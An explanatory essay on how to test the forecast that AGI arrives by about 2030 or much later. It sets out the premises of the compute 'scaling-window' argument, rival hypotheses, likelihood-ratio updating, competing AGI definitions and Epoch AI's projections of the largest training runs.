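# How to Test the Claim That AGI Arrives by About 2030 or Much Later

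## The claim that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Some forecasters put an unusually large share of the probability before about 2030 because of the scaling-window argument. Compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run AI systems, is growing at a pace nobody can sustain for much longer, so AGI will either arrive while that growth lasts or probably take a good while longer.

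Benjamin Todd gives a full statement of it in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Recent AI progress came mainly from growth in compute and in research effort, and research effort itself uses compute.
2. That growth meets limits of power, chips and money between about 2028 and 2032.
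3. When the growth slows, AI capabilities improve more slowly too.
4. So the hazard rate of AGI (the probability that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before) is high inside the window and lower after it, unless AI has by then begun to sustain its own progress.

Todd estimates that the total compute available for training and running AI grows about 3x a year, and that from about 2029 this could fall to about 1.5x, a figure he derives from the supply of chip-making equipment. He puts the turning point at 2028–2032. He writes that progress "won't suddenly halt" but will slow gradually. This makes the argument harder to check, because the first year of a gradual slowdown looks much like an ordinary bad year.

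The argument is also somewhat inconsistent about what is supposed to arrive. Todd defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, but his claim that the yearly probability drops after the window is about AI "capable of contributing to AI research". Read literally, that is a much lower standard, and 2026 systems may already meet it (he reports OpenAI's claim that its best internal model can do a human intern's work). Presumably he means AI good enough at research to keep progress going. Anyone who bases a forecast on the argument should specify which of these they are forecasting.

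### What has driven progress so far

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calculates that 100 H100s running for two months at 30% of their peak speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take more than 300,000 H100s two months at the same speed.

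Developers spend training compute mainly on pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model predicts missing pieces of text, such as the last word of "The capital of France is ...", and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to improve its predictions, over trillions of such pieces. In reinforcement learning, as developers now use it to teach reasoning, the model writes out its working for a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation. The procedure then makes the kind of working that led to a right answer more likely. Reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it, according to 80,000 Hours, and this shift matters for premise 3.

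People in the field measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in frontier language-model training runs is growing 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Todd's figure for total compute is 3x a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. At 1.5x a year, it would take nearly six.

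Reaching a given level of performance also takes less compute than it used to. If it took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Multiplying the growth in physical compute by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute. 80,000 Hours uses figures of 4x a year for training compute and 3x for efficiency, so effective compute grows 12x a year.

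The 3x figure is much less certain than the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2–6x a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a fixed training recipe, and credited the rest of the frontier's improvement to better algorithms. Their central estimate is 6x, but the three families gave quite different slopes, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

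Multiplying the two may not be valid. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed, and the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remainder seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Their models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for large scales are extrapolations. If the extrapolations are right,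 a good part of what people call algorithmic progress would have brought little gain without the growth in compute, which strengthens premise 1.

The research effort in premise 1 has also grown quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. According to Todd, each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. These researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so the two inputs are hard to separate and a shortage of one would hurt the other.

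### Where the growth meets its limits

The range 2028–2032 is wide partly because it covers two limits. Todd expects growth in compute to start slowing after 2028, as AI developers run short of chip-making capacity and electricity, and as the next hundredfold increase starts to cost trillions of dollars. He expects researchers to become scarcer somewhat later, in the early 2030s.

Epoch AI describes how longer lead times would make the slowdown gradual. A laboratory can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money have to wait that much longer. In Epoch's illustration, this delays a trillion-dollar computing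 cluster from around 2030, on the current trend, to around 2035.

These limits are economic and could loosen. Todd points out that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times as much for it, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could invest far more if AI earned trillions. The slowdown may also affect different quantities at different times. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory whose stock of chips is growing more slowly can still enlarge its training runs at the old rate for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the stock. A record training run in 2029 would therefore not refute premise 2.

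### From slower compute to slower capability

Premise 3 needs a measure of capability, and two are in common use. The first is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, so o3 should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. The time horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. For September 2026, 80,000 Hours gives frontier models a time horizon of over 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%.

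The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, places every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D on one scale and fits

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α is a slope particular to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above should score about 73%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it with two reference models, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra's 166, the top score in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, therefore represents a further advance about four-fifths the size of the step between those two. It does not make Astra 11% better than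 GPT-5.

How much would slower compute slow these measures? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. They add the observation that both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that

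growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

with c constant and both rates logarithmic, so that halving one halves the other. On Todd's numbers, compute growth would drop from 0.48 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, a little over a third of its former rate. A time horizon that doubles every four months would then double about every eleven. Todd's own guess is slightly milder: progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce slows sharply too. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues tested whether time horizon rises with compute at the same constant rate in two model families, and it roughly did, but they do not regard two families as decisive.

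Recent history fits poorly with the simple version of this premise. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Frontier training compute kept to its long-run trend of 5x a year, and growth in newly sold chip capacity fell from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x. So capability sped up while compute, if anything, grew more slowly. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, so it could grow much faster than total compute for a couple of years, but that it no longer can because it now takes most of the training budget. I don't see how that reply rules out another new method doing after 2028 what reinforcement learning did in 2024. Todd himself expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, though he thinks researchers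 keep finding them only because compute and talent keep growing.

The main disagreement is over how much algorithms would keep improving capability if compute stopped growing. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that algorithmic progress alone would deliver about 0.3 units a year (between 0.1 and 0.5) with training compute frozen. If so, more than half the current pace would continue without any growth in compute. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much less of it would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them, and capability eventually stops rising. It also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute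 was growing, and might look for other kinds if it stopped, though this is untested because compute has kept growing.

### Why the yearly odds would fall

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard rate is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that it has is about 34%. If the hazard rate then drops to 3%, the next four years add only about 8 percentage points, compared with 23 if it had stayed at 10%. Even if the hazard rate is constant, the probability that AGI arrives in a particular year, as estimated at the start of 2027, is lower for later years because AGI may already have arrived. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the hazard rate itself falls.

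That does not follow from the first three premises alone. Someone who knew that AGI lay just beyond the models of 2030 would expect it soon afterwards, even if progress slowed. Todd still thinks an automated coder is likely in the early 2030s if AI is close when progress slows. The hazard rate drops for a forecaster who does not know how much more compute AGI needs and spreads the possibilities over many orders of magnitude, because slower compute growth covers fewer orders of magnitude each year.

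The exception is AI systems that do AI research, which could stand in for researchers as they run out and earn money to pay for the next round of chips. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues would then no longer apply, because they assume that software alone cannot produce runaway improvement. Dependence on scale would limit this exception too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if the best algorithms need more compute than anyone has, even a leap in their quality cannot deliver unlimited gains until that compute is available.

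Nobody can measure a hazard rate directly, so evidence on premise 4 has to come from the exception and from what happens to the other three premises.

| Premise | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute and research effort drove progress | Capability gained per tenfold increase in compute; algorithmic efficiency, at small and large scales |
| 2. Their growth meets limits around 2028–2032 | Size of the largest training runs; data-centre power in operation; AI chips sold and the leading laboratories' share; capital spending |
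| 3. Slower growth means slower capability gains | Yearly change in the ECI and in time horizons, set against growth in compute over the same period |
| 4. The hazard rate then falls, unless AI sustains its own progress | How much AI speeds up AI research, and whether capability keeps its pace after compute slows |

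## Writing tests that the argument could fail

"AGI by about 2030 or much later" fits almost any outcome. Arrival in 2029 would fall inside the window, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the slow period has begun. The late half of the forecast is especially hard to prove wrong. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that evidence for later dates spreads its forecast over more years, partly because compute and research labour grow more slowly further into the future.

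Few outcomes would be surprising under the odds Todd gives in 80,000 Hours. Very roughly, he assigns 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a later arrival before 2036 and 30% to everything else, and he adds that these can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The odds also don't determine whether the hazard rate falls. If the 40% covers October 2026 to the end of 2029, the rate falls from about 15% a year in that period to about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. If the 40% runs to the end of 2030, the rate rises from about 11% to about 13%. Todd offers the numbers only for rough planning, but a forecaster who adopts them hasn't committed to premise 4.

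AGI before 2030 would also leave the predicted slowdown untested. Premises 2 and 3 concern what happens when the inputs run short, but AGI might design chips or earn the money for new factories before then. Compute growth in 2032 would therefore no longer show what the limits would have done without AGI. Someone who extended the time-horizon trend in a straight line, without considering chip factories, would also have made the same successful forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, that is no better as a test, because everyone who thinks AGI is decades away expected that too.

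### Outcomes that would count against it

Compute still growing about 3x a year in 2031 and 2032 would contradict premise 2. Between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032, the world's AI compute would grow 81-fold at 3x a year, but only fivefold at Todd's 1.5x. That difference is large enough to detect even with rough estimates, whereas over a single year the two rates give figures that differ only by a factor of two. Fast growth up to 2030 would be much weaker evidence, because most people on either side expect it. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, for example, argues that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue until then.

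If compute growth slowed but capabilities kept improving at the same pace, that would contradict premise 3. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons would double about every eleven months once compute grew only 1.5x a year. The rule assumes that slower compute growth has an immediate effect, but they acknowledge that training a model takes time, so a fair test should come a year or two after the slowdown. If time horizons were still doubling every four or five months by then, the rule would have failed.

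A defender could still avoid refutation here, because premise 4 makes an exception for AI that sustains its own progress. Todd writes, "Either progress slows, or AI itself overcomes these bottlenecks", and those two possibilities cover nearly every outcome. The exception is reasonable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats slower growth in inputs as bending the capability trend down and automated AI research as bending it up, so a straight line could hide two large effects that cancel out. But a defender who uses the exception needs separate evidence that AI is speeding up research, measured in a way chosen beforehand. Otherwise, they are treating steady progress as proof that AI is causing it.

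Capabilities could also stall while compute is still growing fast. In the scenario Todd describes, reinforcement learning keeps working on tasks with checkable answers but not on long, ill-defined ones, so AI remains a tool. Once it has automated the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing, open models catch up, investors lose interest, and compute growth then slows too. Compute and capability might both be flat by 2033, and only the order in which they stalled would show whether the cause was a chip shortage or buyers' disappointment with AI.

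Finally, AGI might arrive in the mid-2030s after years of slow compute growth. This would count against premise 4, though less strongly than the other outcomes would count against their premises. AGI in 2032 would barely conflict with Todd's view, since he allows for an automated coder in the early 2030s and AGI perhaps a year later. But AGI in 2035, after five years of slow growth in both compute and capabilities, would suggest that slow growth matters less than he thinks.

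### Four hypotheses to compare

To test the scaling-window argument, we need rival hypotheses that predict different outcomes. The entries below are my judgements of what each hypothesis implies, assuming no deliberate worldwide pause.

| Hypothesis | Compute growth | Capability growth | AGI by end of 2031 | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits bind and progress slows (the scaling-window argument) | Falls from 3x towards 1.5x a year between about 2029 and 2032 | Slows with compute, after a lag | Quite possible, mostly before the slowdown | Only a little more likely than by 2031 |
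| Limits do not bind | Still about 3x a year in 2031–2032 | Keeps its pace | Quite possible | Much more likely than by 2031 |
| Limits bind but software carries progress on | Falls towards 1.5x a year | Keeps its pace or speeds up | Quite possible | Much more likely than by 2031 |
| Returns to compute fail first | About 3x a year until investors lose interest, then falls | Flattens while compute is still growing | Unlikely | Unlikely |

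The 2031 column barely helps distinguish the top three rows, although people will argue about it most. The growth columns are more useful, especially together. Slow compute growth would distinguish the scaling-window argument from the hypothesis that limits do not bind, but not from the hypothesis that software sustains progress. To distinguish the scaling-window argument from the software hypothesis, we need to see how capabilities change after compute growth slows.

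A gradual taper belongs in the top row, and it would be hard to spot at first. Suppose compute growth falls in equal logarithmic steps from 3x in 2028 to 1.5x in 2032, passing through about 2.5x in 2029, 2.1x in 2030 and 1.8x in 2031. On the proportional rule, time horizons would double about every five months in 2029, six in 2030 and eight in 2031. Nobody could confidently tell five months from four using a handful of new models, so capability data would probably be of little use for detecting a taper before 2031.

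A sharp stall would probably have a different cause. Todd gets 1.5x by assuming that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, can support 20% more chips a year while each chip becomes 30% more efficient. Growth well below 1.5x would be slower than this supply limit requires, which would point to a loss of demand or an outside shock. Prices would help show which, because chips and electricity stay expensive and orders queue up in a shortage, whereas prices drop and machines stand idle when demand fails.

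A war over Taiwan is the clearest example of an outside shock. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips, though developers could keep using the chips they had already installed for a while. The resulting slowdown would leave premise 2 undecided, since the limits he describes would not have caused it. But it would be an unusually clean test of premise 3, because compute growth would have slowed for a reason unrelated to how well AI was doing.

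### How much an observation should count

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. To update, multiply the old odds by it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | argument) / P(observation | rivals).

For example, a forecaster might start with even odds between the scaling-window argument and its rivals taken together. She thinks compute growth under 2x a year in 2029–2030 has a probability of 0.8 if the argument is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If she then observes such growth, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, so her odds rise to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. If growth stays above 2x, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, and her probability drops to about 22%.

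The second figure makes this a test. Before seeing the data, she gives slow growth a probability of 0.55 (the average of 0.8 and 0.3), so her average confidence after seeing them is 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22%, or 50%, the same as before. A forecaster who would become more confident whatever the data showed has made an arithmetic mistake or hasn't really assigned the probabilities.

Where the 0.3 comes from matters as well, because the rivals disagree with each other. One way of reaching it, again with invented numbers, is this:

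| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of growth under 2x | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits bind and progress slows | 50% | 0.8 | 73% |
| Limits do not bind | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Limits bind but software carries progress on | 10% | 0.8 | 15% |
| Returns to compute fail first | 10% | 0.4 | 7% |

Slow compute growth raises the probabilities of the software hypothesis and the scaling-window argument by the same factor. If capabilities then kept improving at the same pace until 2032, the two probabilities would diverge. If the chances of that outcome under the four hypotheses are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05, in the order of the table, the probability of the scaling-window argument would fall to about a third and that of the software hypothesis would rise to just over half.

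The 0.8 is also doubtful. In the taper described above, growth is still above 2x in both 2029 and 2030, so someone who expects that version should assign a probability well below 0.8. At 0.5, the same observation would move her only from 50% to about 63%. She has to decide which version she holds before the 2029 figures appear. Otherwise, if the test fails, she will just switch to the taper version.

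The same method shows that the date of AGI is a weak test. Suppose one hypothesis sets the hazard rate at 10% a year through 2030 and 3% afterwards, while another keeps it at 10%. The two give identical odds through 2030, so no outcome before 2031 can favor either one. Five further years without AGI have probability 0.86 under the falling rate and 0.59 under the constant one, which would raise the falling rate's probability only from 50% to 59%. Arrival in 2034 would be stronger evidence, lowering that probability from 50% to about 27%. Either result would come years after the data on compute.

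Adding indicators strengthens the case less when they reflect the same slowdown. Suppose chip sales, data-centre power, capital spending and training runs all slow, and each has a ratio of 2.7. Multiplying the four ratios takes even odds to 98%, but this is valid only if the indicators are independent. Companies spend capital on chips and the chips draw the power, so a single slowdown would show up in all of them. Often one figure is also calculated from another. Todd calculates AI's share of US electricity from chip sales, and Whitfill and colleagues built their series for OpenAI's compute from its spending.

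A forecaster should judge a second indicator by how surprising it is once she knows the first. If chip sales have slowed, a slowdown in spending might have probability 0.95 under the argument and 0.85 under its rivals. That ratio of 1.1 raises her probability for the argument from 73% to 75%. Treating the two indicators as independent would have raised it to 88%. An indicator on which the remaining hypotheses still disagree, such as time horizons after compute has slowed, is far more informative than another measure of chip purchases.

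### Fixing the terms in advance

A test needs a measure, a source, a date, a threshold and, if it mentions AGI, a definition. For premise 2, one might write that the argument fails if the world's total AI computing power, in Epoch AI's estimate as published in mid-2033, grew more than 30-fold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. Over those years, the taper gives about 14-fold growth and continued growth at 3x a year gives 81-fold. The threshold is roughly midway between them in multiplicative terms, so an error of a factor of two wouldn't change the result. A test on 2029–2030 would avoid the long wait, but the taper and continued growth would then be too close together to distinguish with much confidence.

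Thresholds on growth rates stay useful longer than thresholds on levels. Whitfill and colleagues projected that slower compute growth would delay a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. Time horizons have since started growing faster. If they double every four months from 16 hours in September 2026, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in little more than a year, well before any compute slowdown could affect the result. Their rule about growth rates can still be tested. They published a web app that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so a forecaster can record the rule's prediction for each path compute might take.

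Todd had a similar experience with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had saturated it by September 2026. He could report the miss plainly because he had given numbers and dates. A test should also name a fallback source, in case its benchmark saturates as FrontierMath did. Todd writes that METR can't make new tasks fast enough to keep up with the models, so a test that relies on METR's 50% time horizon may have no usable measurement in 2031.

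Forecasters should also write down any exemptions from the test. Todd's odds, for example, assume no major pause. A forecaster who makes the same assumption should say what counts as a pause (a law, an agreement between laboratories, a few months without large training runs) and whether a pause would void the whole test or only the part about premise 2.

### Which AGI?

Four definitions in current use show how much this choice matters. The forecasting site Metaculus has a weak version and a full version. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* set out the weak version in its original wording, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the criteria for the full version. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*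 (2026) uses a much broader standard for its panel of experts and successful forecasters. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, a milestone on the way to AGI.

| Definition | What the system must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | Pass a basic Turing test (judges take it for a person in conversation); score 90% on common-sense language questions; reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics; explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Public demonstration or a credible statement by the developer; three people vote on disputes |
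| Metaculus, full | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to unmask it; assemble a model car from instructions; average 90% across a broad knowledge test; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Demonstration, credible statement by the developer or a three-person vote |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; be on sale | More than half of the panel |
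| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI | No formal judge |

Forecasters' median dates range from September 2027 for the weak version on Metaculus to 2050 for the institute's definition, if AGI arrives before 2100. The definitions can't simply be ranked from easiest to hardest, though. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's standard is too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The weak version also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and a capable model trained on much of the internet might fail for that reason alone.

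A laboratory could replace its coders with AI in 2029, a system could meet the full Metaculus criteria in 2035 after years of slow compute growth, and the institute's panel could agree in 2042 that AGI exists. The first date falls inside the window and the last comes much later, so both fit the argument. Only the Metaculus date counts against it. A forecaster who waits until 2042 to choose a definition could therefore choose whether the argument was right.

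Small differences in wording can matter almost as much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The earlier date was for AI able to do any task a human can, and the later one was for AI able to do any occupation, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*. Doing every task would seem to include doing every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap presumably comes from how people read the question.

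Letting a panel decide creates its own problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes another question in the institute's survey, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios at the end of 2030. Expecting 30% of a panel to pick a scenario isn't the same as thinking it 30% likely. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

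Of the four definitions, the institute's is the closest to "almost all cognitive work", but its cost limit somewhat favors the scaling-window argument. If chips become scarce, the cost of running a model falls more slowly, so a system that is already capable enough may take longer to qualify. It would be worth recording separately when a system first meets the performance standard and when it becomes cheap enough. The automated coder better suits the exception in premise 4, which depends on whether AI can keep AI research going, but outsiders would have to rely largely on the company's word for when it had happened.

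## Measuring the largest training runs against their projected ceiling

The size of the largest training run is the most familiar measure of growth in AI compute, and under premise 2 this growth will meet limits. The best-known estimate of how far runs can grow is from 2024, when Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep rising 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

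The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP figure that people often treat as a ceiling is also just an extrapolation of the trend. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year brings that to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch found that physical limits left room for the trend to continue, but did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for it.

### How four limits became FLOP figures

Epoch calculated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could secure 10–40% of the available power or chips. The table lists chips in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100) and data in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

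| Limit | What Epoch expected one run could draw on by 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One developer's share of US data-centre capacity, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | As many steps as fit into a run of limited length | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

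To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to be 4x more energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch thought the best-supplied developer could probably gather about 8 gigawatts.

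The constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the manufacture of that memory. Epoch used the suppliers' expansion plans to project that chip production would grow 30–100% a year. After dividing the stock of chips among competing laboratories and setting some aside to serve users, it estimated that a median of 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

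The data limit follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. For D tokens, this gives

compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D².

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs roughly 800 trillion tokens, so the projection depends on adding images and video or training on the same data more than once. Epoch left out synthetic (AI-generated) data, which it thought might remove the limit but would require about twice the compute.

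Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next. If the data centres sit on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, synchronising them after each batch takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run can process at most about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens a batch, that is still enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between chips inside a site produce the somewhat lower range in the table.

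Epoch expected power to limit growth first and chips second. It also thought power would be easier to expand, since a developer could have new power stations built within three to five years. The range for power spans a factor of 100, which is more than four years of growth at 3x a year, so the projection does little to narrow down when growth has to slow.

### What Epoch changed in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, still finds that training compute could grow 4–5x a year to 2030, but puts that year's largest run at about 10²⁹ FLOP. It also describes this as 1,000 times today's leading models. These figures agree only if today's models took about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, and 1,000 times that would be 5 × 10²⁹. Forecasters who use the projection should therefore use the absolute figure.

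The more important change is in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI expected in 2024 to triple but which seemed by 2025 to have settled at around two months. A developer who trains for too long risks losing to one who starts later with better chips and algorithms. A run that lasts a third as long needs three times the hardware to reach the same total compute. Epoch estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing replaced that contribution, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3x, even without a shortage of power or chips.

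*AI in 2030* calls investment the largest uncertainty, whereas the 2024 study mostly set it aside. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest run of 2030 would cost $200 billion if the trend continues, but only $30 billion if AI disappoints investors over the next two years. The lower figure already looks too low. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, represents about $35 billion of capital, according to Epoch AI, although this includes more than the computing hardware.

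A footnote in *AI in 2030* supports the scaling-window argument better than any of the four limits. The largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while under way. If runs grow 4x a year and capacity grows 2.3x, as the report projects, that share reaches 40% after five years, and runs can't keep growing faster than capacity for much longer. If capacity grows 3x a year instead, the share reaches only about 10%, and developers could keep scaling runs at 4x a year for several more years.

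### How an earlier ceiling fared

Lohn and Musser (2022) looked for a limit before Epoch did. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *AI and Compute*, examined a trend that OpenAI had described in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11x a year. They calculated the cost of continuing this trend at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. By May 2023, a single run would have cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion), and by June 2026, more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would slip by only 11 months. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

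The trend did break. Extended from their figure for the end of 2021, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2025. Grok 4, released that July, was trained with about 1/400 of that.

From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.4x a year. This was not the projected world, in which progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted that growth had slowed in the early 2020s and suggested that demand for the largest models was weakening. Even this slower growth was fast enough to transform the field.

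Lohn and Musser's individual limits were less accurate than their conclusion. They thought coordinating many chips was arguably the main obstacle, and cited experts who doubted that developers could go much beyond what they had already done. The largest example they described used 4,480 chips, and two years later Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3.1. They also estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, but according to the 2024 Epoch study, Nvidia shipped 3.76 million in 2023.

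That last error hardly mattered to their forecast. When compute grows 11x a year, misjudging the supply by a factor of ten moves the date when training runs hit the ceiling by about a year, as Lohn and Musser pointed out. At 3x a year the same mistake moves it by two years, so today's forecasters need better estimates of supply than they did. Forecasters also need to say how slow growth must become. The 2022 prediction that the trend would break was correct, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that scaling was nearly over.

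### The path from Grok 4 to 2030

Going from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030 is a 400-fold increase in five and a half years, or about 3x a year. That is well below the recent trend of 5x a year, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4x to 6x.

| Growth after July 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | Early 2029 |
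| 3x a year | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | End of 2030 |
| 1.5x a year | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2040 |

The table shows why reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would be a poor test of premise 2. If runs grew 5x a year until the end of 2028 and only 1.5x a year after that, they would still pass 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2029, a year early, despite the sharp slowdown that the scaling-window argument predicts.

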